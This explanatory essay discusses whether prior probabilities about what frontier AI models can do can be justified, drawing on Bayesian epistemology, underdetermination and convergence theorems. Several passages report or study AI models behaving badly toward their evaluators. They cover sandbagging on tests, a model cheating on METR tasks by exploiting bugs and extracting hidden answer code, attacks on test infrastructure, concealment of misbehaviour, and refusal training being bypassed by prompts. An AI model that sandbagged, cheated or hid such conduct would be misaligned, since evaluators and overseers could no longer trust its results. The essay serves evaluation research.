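# Can prior probabilities about what frontier AI models can do be justified?

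## What is a prior, and what does a claim about a model's capability say?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Most are large language models, which are programs that produce text, computer code or commands to other software in response to a request. Before a release, the developer and sometimes outside testers try to find out whether the new model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers without human guidance. They seldom get a definite answer, so they judge how likely the model is to have the ability, based partly on the test results and partly on how likely the ability seemed beforehand. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards.

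Philosophers have long disagreed about what could make one prior better than another. The dispute matters for AI because test results often fit several conflicting accounts of what a model can do, so two careful people with the same results but different priors may reach different conclusions.

### How a prior combines with evidence

The rule for combining them is Bayes' theorem. Its handiest form uses odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival:

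posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, R for the rival, E for the evidence and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E:

P(H|E) / P(R|E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|R)]

*Prior probability*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a detective who thinks two murder suspects, Miss Scarlet and Mustard, are equally likely to be guilty. After learning that the victim was poisoned, the detective moves to 75% for Scarlet and 25% for Mustard. The odds on Scarlet went from 1:1 to 3:1, so the detective must think poison is three times as probable if Scarlet is the killer than if Mustard is. A colleague who started at 10% for Scarlet, or odds of 1:9, and gave the clue the same weight would move to 3:9, or 25%. The two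 agree on how strongly the clue points to Scarlet and both calculate correctly, but only the detective now thinks she probably did it.

The multiplication follows from conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes in terms of possibilities. A person who learns E sets the probability of every possibility that E excludes to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. Someone who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another therefore stays twice as confident. Suppose the detective gave Scarlet and Mustard 50 percentage points each, and that 30 of Scarlet's points and 10 of Mustard's were on stories with poison in them. After the clue, only those 30 and 10 points survive, so the odds are 3:1 for Scarlet.

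"Prior" is a relative word. Once the detective knows about the poison, 75% is the prior for whatever clue comes next.

### Ur-priors and working priors

If we remove the evidence in that chain one piece at a time, we end with an assignment of probabilities that precedes all evidence about the world, which philosophers call an ur-prior. It is an idealisation, and philosophers do not all mean the same thing by it. Meacham notes in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that writers who base their updating rule on ur-priors have understood the rule in different ways. One way to interpret an ur-prior draws on Eagle (2023), who in *Probability and Inductive Logic* takes evidential support to be relative to an ideal perspective that need not match anyone's actual attitudes. On this reading, an ur-prior is a standard for assessing people's opinions, and nobody has to have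 held it.

Most of the philosophical argument is about ur-priors, because there are no facts left to appeal to in choosing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The rules of probability and conditionalization alone do not determine whether that person should become more confident that the next raven will be black. Confidence can rise, stay the same or fall, depending on which consistent prior the person started with.

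Evaluators and forecasters always use working priors, which already include background knowledge, rather than priors of this kind. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had placed its new model Terra at the higher of its two danger levels for hacking ability, a level the company had first assigned to another model, GPT-6 Astra, on 1 September. Anyone estimating Terra's abilities just before its tests could have drawn on Astra's results and on the record of Terra's predecessor. A working prior is therefore a posterior based on earlier evidence, and critics can dispute it on factual grounds, for example by arguing that Astra was a poor comparison or that the estimate left out something known. The deeper problem remains, because whoever weighed the earlier evidence also had to start from a prior.

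### What a capability claim asserts

A probability needs a definite hypothesis, and "the model can write malware" is less definite than it looks. The most careful account of such claims is the philosophers Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They begin with the problems of taking "can do it" to mean "did it in the test".

A single success doesn't show that a model has an ability, because it may be luck. A program that picks its words at random can't do arithmetic, but it has some chance of printing the correct answer to any sum. Failure is also a poor guide, because performance depends on circumstances that have little to do with the ability. In Harding and Sharadin's running example, a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may fail to in bad light. A language model may likewise fail with one wording of a request and succeed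 with another. A success can also happen for the wrong reason. Kevin might have memorised the particular vases he is shown, and a model instructed to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right. Harding and Sharadin also cite work on a real case, showing that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on tests of logical inference to crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

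They propose, roughly, that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed were it "trying". By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, not that the model wants anything. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions (the wording of the request, the settings for generating text, the surrounding software) under which, reliably across test questions, the output succeeds if the model is trying.

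They also give a behavioural test for whether an output is an attempt at the task. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and not otherwise. A model that is adding should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when "what is 23 + 34" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to answer 57 fails the test because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24. An evaluator who follows their procedure discards the outputs that were not attempts, counts successes among the rest, and is less confident in the verdict when fewer attempts remain. They concede that behaviour alone will not always reveal what an output was directed at, and that researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

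The analysis separates training and prompting methods that change whether a model tries a task from those that change whether it succeeds. Including a few solved examples in the request (few-shot prompting) mostly affects whether the model tries, by specifying which task the output should address. Getting the model to write out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting) raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Training on human ratings of the model's answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) makes the model attempt harmful tasks much less often but, for most abilities, doesn't change how often an attempt succeeds. Harding and Sharadin point out that such training changes the model's parameters relatively little, that modest further training easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. A model's refusal to do a task is therefore weak evidence that it lacks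 the ability.

They raise a hard case themselves, in which training works so well that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed *if* it tried. They suggest a fix from the literature on human abilities, which is to require that the model have some action practically available to it that would succeed if tried. For a text-only model, an action is "available" if the output has a reasonable probability. This seems to work, but it lets some of the model's tendencies back into the definition of what it can do.

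The definition requires only *some* set of conditions, so one good demonstration can establish an ability, while denying one means ruling out every set of conditions, including those that nobody has tried. Anyone assigning a probability also has to state the conditions. Harding and Sharadin observe that a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability but lacks the ability as deployed. Two people who give 10% and 60% to "the model can write malware" may agree about the evidence if one means the filtered product and the other means the bare model with tools.

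### Capability, elicited performance and propensity

Testers observe elicited performance, which is how well the model did with the prompts, tools and extra training they gave it. Their effort to draw out the model's abilities in this way is called elicitation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives examples in draft policy wording for developers, including trying several kinds of surrounding software ("scaffolds"), training the model to use tools, and reading transcripts for simple failures. The stated purpose is to avoid underestimating the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, testers try to approximate everything that a capable adversary could extract, so they use the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, OpenAI regards the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound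 on what may emerge later.

A model's propensity, its tendency to behave in a certain way, is something else again. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard curve from educational testing,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's level of ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. At θ = b the chance of success is one half. More ability always raises that chance, whereas a propensity can lower it by being too strong or too weak. For example, if a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a very timid or very reckless model fails to pick it. The researchers therefore multiply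 two such curves, one rising at the lower edge of the acceptable band and one falling at the upper edge, and rescale the product to peak at 1. As the upper edge goes to infinity, the result becomes the capability curve.

The method was tested on six families of language models, with each model's tendencies pushed in both directions. Propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. The propensity questions were deliberately easy so that lack of ability would not affect the measurement, and it is unclear how well the method works on hard tasks where capability and propensity both affect the result.

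A model's ability to do something and its tendency to do it can change in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was considerably better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting security flaws. It also reports a test designed to tempt models, which used very hard hacking exercises where a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are the developer's own figures from a simulated setting, but they show why we need separate probabilities for what a model can do and what it will do.

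### Dangerous-capability evaluations and their thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model for an ability that could contribute to serious harm. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and it defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target given only a high-level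 goal.

Developers use thresholds because test scores come in degrees, while most decisions, such as whether to release a model, are yes or no. Safeguards also use substantial resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder to argue the danger away once a valuable model is ready. Some doubt that the thresholds bind developers. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the policy guarantees no mitigation practices.

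Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is itself a judgement under uncertainty. Automated tests have "indicative" pass marks, but OpenAI's internal safety group decides on all the available evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that the model might have reached that level. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that it had. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data, so the testers built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra produced complete attacks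 on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

Nobody published a number at any of these stages, but the framework still relies on probabilities. It applies to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, and work on safeguards starts once a model "appears likely" to cross one. Someone has to make both estimates before the decisive tests.

### What "justified" can mean

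People who ask whether such an estimate is justified may be asking for quite different things.

They may want it to be *coherent*, that is, to fit with the person's other probabilities. An evaluator who gives 75% to "the model can do this" and 30% to "it cannot" is incoherent. If she is willing to bet at those rates, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the model can do it and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it cannot, so she will spend $105 and collect exactly $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument from this sort of guaranteed loss as perhaps the most influential one for obeying the rules of probability. Coherence is a weak demand, though, because she could satisfy it by giving the two claims 1% and 99%, or 99% and 1%.

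Or they may want the number to be *supported by the evidence*, in something like Eagle's sense, meaning that it is the probability the total evidence warrants, regardless of what anyone believes. Critics who call a prior arbitrary usually mean that it lacks this kind of support.

A probability can also be justified because a *reliable method* produced it. Philosophers called reliabilists take this view of belief in general. A forecaster may have an excellent record even if she can't explain her numbers. Two common ways to check her record are calibration and the Brier score. Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies. If she gives 70% to each of twenty claims and fourteen prove true, she is calibrated at 70%. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. A forecast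 of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false. The two measures can rank forecasts differently. Suppose five models out of ten have some ability. A forecaster who says 50% for each is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, while one who says 90% for the five that have it and 10% for the others is slightly off in calibration but scores 0.01.

Lastly, a probability may be *sensible to act on*, which depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. If a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth having at any probability above 2%, so a company may reasonably treat a model as dangerous while thinking that it probably is not. If the company thinks the probability of danger is 10%, reporting that the model is probably dangerous would misinform everyone else who needs the number.

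The check on reliability is the difficult one to apply to capability claims, because calibration and the Brier score both require known outcomes. A demonstration establishes that a model has an ability. If no demonstration ever comes, the scorer has to decide whether to record the ability as absent (a 0) or leave the claim unscored.

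## Why can test results not settle the matter without a prior?

An evaluator who looks for a dangerous ability and never sees it has a null result, and very different facts about the model could lie behind it. Suppose a model tries 20 times to break into a well-defended test server and fails every time. The evaluator can think of three explanations:

- A: the model cannot do it.
- B: the model can do it, but her prompts and tools bring out a success in only 5% of attempts.
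- C: the model can do it but deliberately fails in tests, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Twenty failures are certain if A is true, and also if C is true and the model never slips. If B is true and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The evaluator multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by the probability of 20 failures under it, then rescales the products to sum to one. The table shows the results for two evaluators, one who tends to take failures at face value and one who is suspicious of them.

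| Hypothesis | Probability of 20 failures | Trusting evaluator: prior | Trusting evaluator: posterior | Suspicious evaluator: prior | Suspicious evaluator: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cannot | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B: can, poorly elicited | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| C: can, withholds | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

(Because of rounding, one column adds up to slightly more than 1.) Both evaluators have learned something, since B lost more than half its probability in each case. Yet the trusting evaluator now puts the chance that the model can break in at about one in nine, while the suspicious one puts it at about one in two. The tests did not change the odds of A to C, which are still 16:1 for the trusting evaluator and 4:3 for the suspicious one. Thousands more failures in the same set-up would push B's probability close to zero but leave those odds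 the same, so A would end up at 94% for one evaluator and 57% for the other.

Real null results have the same gap. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Astra's successes show that the test was possible, but not whether Sol lacked the ability, needed better prompts or held back. The institute said that its results showed the models' minimum capabilities, but repeated failures don't establish a minimum.

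Commentators occasionally say openly that their view rests more on a prior than on test results. When GPT-6.2's scores on some biology tests fell slightly, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that he was worried about sandbagging, but more because he worries about it in general than because of the scores.

### The objection and where it comes from

A sceptic can build a general argument on such cases:

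1. If two rival hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence leaves their odds exactly where the priors put them.
2. A posterior that favours one of them is therefore warranted only if the prior odds were.
3. Nothing that anyone has observed warrants the prior odds.
4. So the posterior is unwarranted.

The first premise is arithmetic, because multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The second assumes that correct calculation cannot create support that was missing at the start. Huemer, in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, compares this to a deduction from two statements, one well supported and the other chosen arbitrarily. The conclusion would not be justified even if the deduction were valid.

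Huemer also shows that the trouble does not depend on an exact tie. If p is the prior of a hypothesis and L is the likelihood ratio of the hypothesis to its negation, then

posterior = pL / (pL + 1 − p).

For any fixed L above zero, each posterior between 0 and 1 comes from exactly one prior, so someone who is free to choose any prior can reach any posterior. If we consider only A and B, 20 failures give an L of about 2.8. Two evaluators can then both follow the rules for updating and report 99% and 10% for A, if the first starts at about 97% and the second at about 4%.

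The objection adapts an older worry in the philosophy of science, underdetermination, which arises when the available evidence fits two or more rival hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* names the French physicist Pierre Duhem as the classic source. He argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics on its own. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments and circumstances, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is false, but not which. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they supposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error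 was in Newton's theory.

Likewise, the claim that the model can break in predicts a success only if the prompts are good enough, the tools work and the model tries. Twenty failures count against the claim and these three assumptions taken together. B and C both still hold that the model can break in, but B blames the prompts and C thinks the model didn't try.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, claiming that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs. Larry Laudan replied that Quine had shown only what people *could* go on believing, not what they could reasonably believe. This is a fair point, and it applies to AI models too, since A and C may fit the failures equally well without being equally believable. But an evaluator who dismisses C as far-fetched is giving it a low prior, and the sceptic wants to know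 what justifies that prior.

Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the broader thesis that evidence always underdetermines theory is little more than speculation based on an impoverished account of induction. The objection about AI models can survive his criticism because it needs only one rival as serious as C, not an equally well-fitting rival to every hypothesis.

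### Temporary and permanent ties

Some ties between theories last only until somebody finds the right experiment. Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* gives the example of the particle and wave theories of light, which competed for almost a hundred years before an experiment separated them. Other ties are permanent. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could distinguish the two.

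The tie between "cannot" and "can, but poorly elicited" is usually temporary. If better tools would raise a capable model's success rate from 5% to 30%, the probability that it fails 20 times in a row falls from 36% to less than 0.1%.

Separating A from C is harder, because C as stated predicts failure in every test. C has the same structure as a rival that the philosopher Andre Kukla constructed for any theory, in which the world obeys the theory when somebody is observing it and behaves differently when nobody is. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that such rivals threaten all knowledge equally and so pose no special problem for science. Sandbagging is a more serious rival because it has consequences outside the test, and there is evidence that bears on it, such as whether a model can tell that it is being tested.

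Suppose an evaluator runs a new check that would expose a withholding model half the time, and the check finds nothing. This result is twice as probable under A as under C, so the trusting evaluator's odds go from 16:1 to 32:1 and the suspicious evaluator's from 4:3 to 8:3.

A determined believer in C can answer that the model fooled the new check too. Tulodziecki points out that repeating this kind of repair can turn a temporary tie into one that is permanent for practical purposes. Each repair normally makes the believer's position less probable, since "the model fools both checks" cannot be more probable than "the model fools the old one". The probability stays the same only for someone who was sure from the start that a model able to fool one check would fool them all. Duhem trusted scientists to use "good sense" in deciding when to stop making repairs, though he admitted that good sense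 is vague and does not come to everyone at the same time.

Even a temporary tie may last too long, because the evaluator needs an answer before the model is released. If the model withholds an ability in tests and uses it after release, its behaviour will settle the question too late.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

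METR usually marks detected cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

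Much of this spread comes from a choice of definition. "Sol can finish 11-hour tasks half the time by permitted means" and "Sol can get a pass on 270-hour tasks half the time by any means" describe different abilities. Both statements could be true, so no experiment could decide between them. A company that wants working software needs to know what Sol can do by permitted means, whereas someone worried about models breaking out of their restrictions may care more about what it can do by any means.

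Test results can underdetermine what a model can do even after the evaluator has fixed the definition. Suppose she wants to know what Sol can do by permitted means. If Sol cheated on a run, it may have been unable to solve the task honestly, or it may have been able to and taken a shortcut. Marking the run as a failure assumes that Sol was unable. Discarding the run avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is enormous. Apparent successes are ambiguous too, because Sol may have cheated without METR noticing. This ambiguity seems temporary. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so new runs with clearer instructions and fewer bugs might resolve it.

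The line between definition and evidence is not always so easy to draw. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as a measure of capability already presupposes a theory of what capability is. In one of their models, the score on a question is

score = θ + s + ε,

where θ is the model's ability on that question, s is a shift caused by the wording and ε is random error. If the test has only one wording per question, an average score of 0.6 fits an ability of 0.7 with an unlucky wording (s = −0.1) and an ability of 0.5 with a lucky one (s = +0.1). Jo and Wilson get a definite answer by assuming that the shifts average out to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing the question. Trying more wordings would show how much the score varies, but it could not confirm the assumption, because nobody ever observes the ability apart from some wording. In effect the assumption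 defines ability as average performance over natural wordings.

METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In effect, METR relied on a prior because the test results could not support the conclusions. That seems reasonable, but critics could object that Sol's developer supplied the scores and that more than one growth curve may fit the trend.

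Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported in November that METR had since added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. These harder tasks let METR measure higher levels of capability, but they don't remove the ambiguity about cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

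### The hypothesis nobody listed

The calculation for the 20 failures assumed that A, B and C were the only possibilities, but someone may have configured the server so badly that no break-in could register. Similarly, an observer who explained every pass on METR's tasks as either ability or luck would have missed the runs in which the model got hold of hidden information.

Duhem saw this difficulty in the dispute over light. Even a decisive experiment against the particle theory would not have proved the wave theory, because light might have been something nobody had imagined. Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists usually face this difficulty. As physics moved from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to present-day theories, the evidence at each stage also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet conceived. He infers that our present theories probably have unconceived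 rivals too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher responds that critics should first produce a rival explanation, and then scientists can consider whether it is serious.

Kitcher's policy works well enough for comparing the theories under consideration, but less well for estimating the probability that a model lacks an ability, because that probability depends on every possibility, including those the evaluator has not thought of.

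She can set some probability aside for "something else". Suppose the trusting evaluator sets aside 10% and scales her other priors down to 0.72, 0.135 and 0.045. To update, she needs the probability of 20 failures if "something else" is true, which nobody can calculate for an unstated hypothesis. If that probability is 1, her probability for A becomes 79%. If it is 0.1, her probability for A becomes 87%. The odds of A to C are 16:1 either way, so her comparison of the named hypotheses doesn't change, but her overall probability for A depends partly on a guess.

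### Can evidence support the prior itself?

Huemer shows that the simplest rule for drawing conclusions from results without a prior contradicts itself. The rule sets the probability of success on the next attempt equal to the fraction of successes so far. His example is about green clover, but it also applies to test runs. Suppose that the first and third of three attempts succeeded. The rule gives the fourth attempt a 2/3 chance of success, and if it succeeds the fraction rises to 3/4, so the chance that the next two both succeed is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. But the evaluator could also apply the rule to pairs of past attempts. Only one of the three pairs consists of two successes, which makes the chance 1/3.

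A more sophisticated rule may avoid the contradiction, but it won't remove the need for a prior. Huemer argues that any rule that obeys the laws of probability gives the same answers as starting from some prior and conditionalizing on the evidence. Anyone who adopts such a rule still has to explain what is wrong with the priors that conflict with it.

Refusing to draw conclusions from tests still constrains one's probabilities. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines the advice that a system's behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. He translates the advice into probabilities and argues that it has the absurd consequence that failing a task would be evidence that the system has the theoretical feature that would give a reason to expect the ability.

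A better reply to the sceptic is that observations do support working priors. Huemer discusses a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported statistically significant evidence in eight of nine experiments that people can sense future events. Huemer attributed the results to chance because he already thought such an ability extremely improbable. He notes that he could defend that low prior by citing hoaxes and failed attempts to repeat earlier findings.

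The two evaluators can argue about sandbagging in the same way. The trusting one might defend her 5% by citing earlier models that failed a test and never showed the ability later. The suspicious one might cite METR's report that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, or that it reasoned about the evaluation environment. One may turn out to be much better informed than the other. Indirect evidence like this has a respectable history in science. Tulodziecki recounts an example from Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, who argue that Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, supported atomic theory without being a consequence of it, because it supported statistical mechanics, the larger programme to which atomic theory belonged.

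So the claim that nothing observed warrants the prior is too strong if it means that observation never helps. But each of these supporting inferences needed a prior of its own. An evaluator who cites the record of earlier models assumes that the new one will resemble them, which their record alone can't establish. Huemer illustrates this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". A thing is grue if someone observed it before now and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every shamrock anyone has seen is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "the next one will be green" and "the next one will be grue", which would make it blue. In the same way, a record with no sandbagging fits both "models don't sandbag" and "models didn't sandbag until this one".

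Past observations of shamrocks fit both the hypothesis about green and its rival, so they can't explain why we prefer the first. Appealing to earlier evidence only moves the question back a step, until we reach the ur-prior, the probabilities we start with before any evidence. Huemer concludes that all reasoning from evidence needs some background probabilities that observation cannot justify.

Huemer doesn't conclude that the resulting posteriors are unwarranted. That would follow only if nothing but observation could warrant a prior, and he thinks this assumption leads to unacceptable conclusions. Chemists' experiments are logically compatible with water consisting of sodium and uranium, provided that hydrogen and oxygen turn into those elements when they burn together and turn back when an electric current splits the water. If every starting point were as good as any other, a rational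 person with all our evidence could believe that. Huemer thinks we can rule out some starting points by reason alone, although he admits that nobody has systematically described which ones.

The water example is less persuasive when applied to sandbagging, because practically everyone finds the sodium theory absurd, while informed people disagree about how likely a model is to withhold an ability. Huemer says that reason need only limit the prior to a range. If that range is 0.1 to 0.9, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 brings the posterior to between 0.917 and 0.999, and most of the disagreement disappears. But the theorems on eventual agreement also require evidence that separates the hypotheses. If the only evidence is failed attempts, the likelihood ratio between A and C is 1, and two people who began at 0.1 and 0.9 will still be at 0.1 and 0.9.

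## Will enough testing make the prior irrelevant?

The classic Bayesian reply to worries about unsupported priors is to collect more evidence. As people with very different priors update on the same results, their opinions should converge, until it hardly matters where they started. Stewart and Sterkenburg, in *Peirce, Pedigree, Probability*, find the idea in the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that investigation leads people with the most opposed views to the same result. They also quote a 1963 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage and two co-authors, in which two neighbours may disagree radically about how a coin will behave, but will ordinarily hold almost indistinguishable opinions after a long run of flips. Savage and his co-authors thought this was one reason people call empirical research objective.

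On this view, two evaluators who disagree about a model haven't tested it enough. Several mathematical theorems support the view, but only under conditions that tests of AI models don't always meet.

### What the convergence theorems prove

Savage's own result, from 1954, covers a simple case. There is a finite list of hypotheses, the trials are independent, and no two hypotheses give the outcomes the same probabilities. Let T be the true hypothesis, R a rival, and L₁, L₂ and so on the likelihood ratios of T to R from each trial. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' theorem into a sum:

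log posterior odds = log prior odds + log L₁ + log L₂ + … + log Lₙ

If T is true, log L averages some positive number D. The sum of the evidence therefore grows roughly as n × D while the log prior odds stay fixed, so the evidence eventually outweighs any prior that gave T some chance. Suppose a coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 60% of the time. D is then about 0.02, using natural logarithms. Someone who starts at 1000:1 against the fair coin needs a sum of 6.9 to reach even odds, which takes about 340 flips on average.

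The formula also shows how convergence can fail. If someone gives T a prior of zero, the log prior odds are minus infinity and no amount of evidence can change them. If each outcome is equally probable under both hypotheses, as it is under "cannot" and "can, but always withholds" in an ordinary test, then D is zero and the odds never change.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962, which needs neither a finite list nor independent trials. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* works through the proof for two people who watch the same endless stream of data. If neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, both should be certain that their forecasts of the whole remaining stream will merge. The distance between their forecasts is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event in the future data, so 0 means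 full agreement and 1 means complete disagreement. If one person rules out more than the other, only the one who rules out more can be certain of merging.

The proof tracks the probability that the first person gave to the data so far, divided by the probability that the second gave to it. From the second person's point of view, the expected next value of this ratio is always its present value, as with a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Such a quantity is called a martingale, and a martingale that can't go below zero must eventually settle down. If the two people still disagreed seriously about the future, new data would keep moving the ratio, so once it has settled, their forecasts must be nearly the same.

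Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved similar results for hypotheses stated in a formal language that combines arithmetic with terms for observable properties, which can express general laws as well as predictions about particular trials. Their results hold under certain general conditions, and the evidence must eventually be able to distinguish any two ways the world might be. A true hypothesis with a prior above zero will then, with probability 1, become as good as certain. The probabilities of two people who give zero to the same statements will likewise converge. Gaifman and Snir regard a zero prior for a consistent statement as a kind of dogmatism, because no evidence can change it. They also show that a prior must be a more complex function if it is to give some chance to a wider class of statements.

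### The conditions on the guarantee

Stewart and Sterkenburg object that the condition about zeros already restricts the choice of priors. Opinions merge essentially only among people who rule out the same things, so people can't start wherever they like, although the classic reply was attractive because it seemed to let them. For a short list of hypotheses, everyone can meet the condition by giving each one at least a small probability. But it is generally impossible to give every possibility a positive probability when there are infinitely many, as with an endless series of test results. A group whose members are sure to agree must then have dismissed some possibilities before seeing any evidence, and another group could have dismissed different ones.

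Stewart and Sterkenburg also cite a proof that, if we relax the condition slightly, two people's opinions can move further apart even as they share an endless supply of evidence. Simon Huttegger, who has defended the use of these theorems, concedes that we may be unable to argue someone into a suitable prior by appealing to their rationality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorems establish only certainty that opinions will merge, not that they actually will, and that the long run may be too long to help anyone. The proofs also rely on countable additivity, a disputed rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities.

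Stewart and Sterkenburg quote Savage's remark that for any programme of observation fixed in advance, however extensive, there will typically be pairs of opinions, neither of them extreme, that it can't be expected to bring close together. An evaluator with a testing budget and a release date is running such a programme.

Agreement can be slow even when nothing goes wrong. In QuantEcon's simulation, a sceptic who starts by giving a coin an 11% chance of heads and an optimist who starts at 89% both watch 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. By the end, the sceptic would give the next flip about a 64% chance of heads and the optimist about 65%. But the distance between their forecasts of all future flips is still 0.23, which means they give some events probabilities 23 percentage points apart. By QuantEcon's approximation, the distance after n flips is 5.85/√n, so reducing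 it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips.

### A clean record of 520 trials

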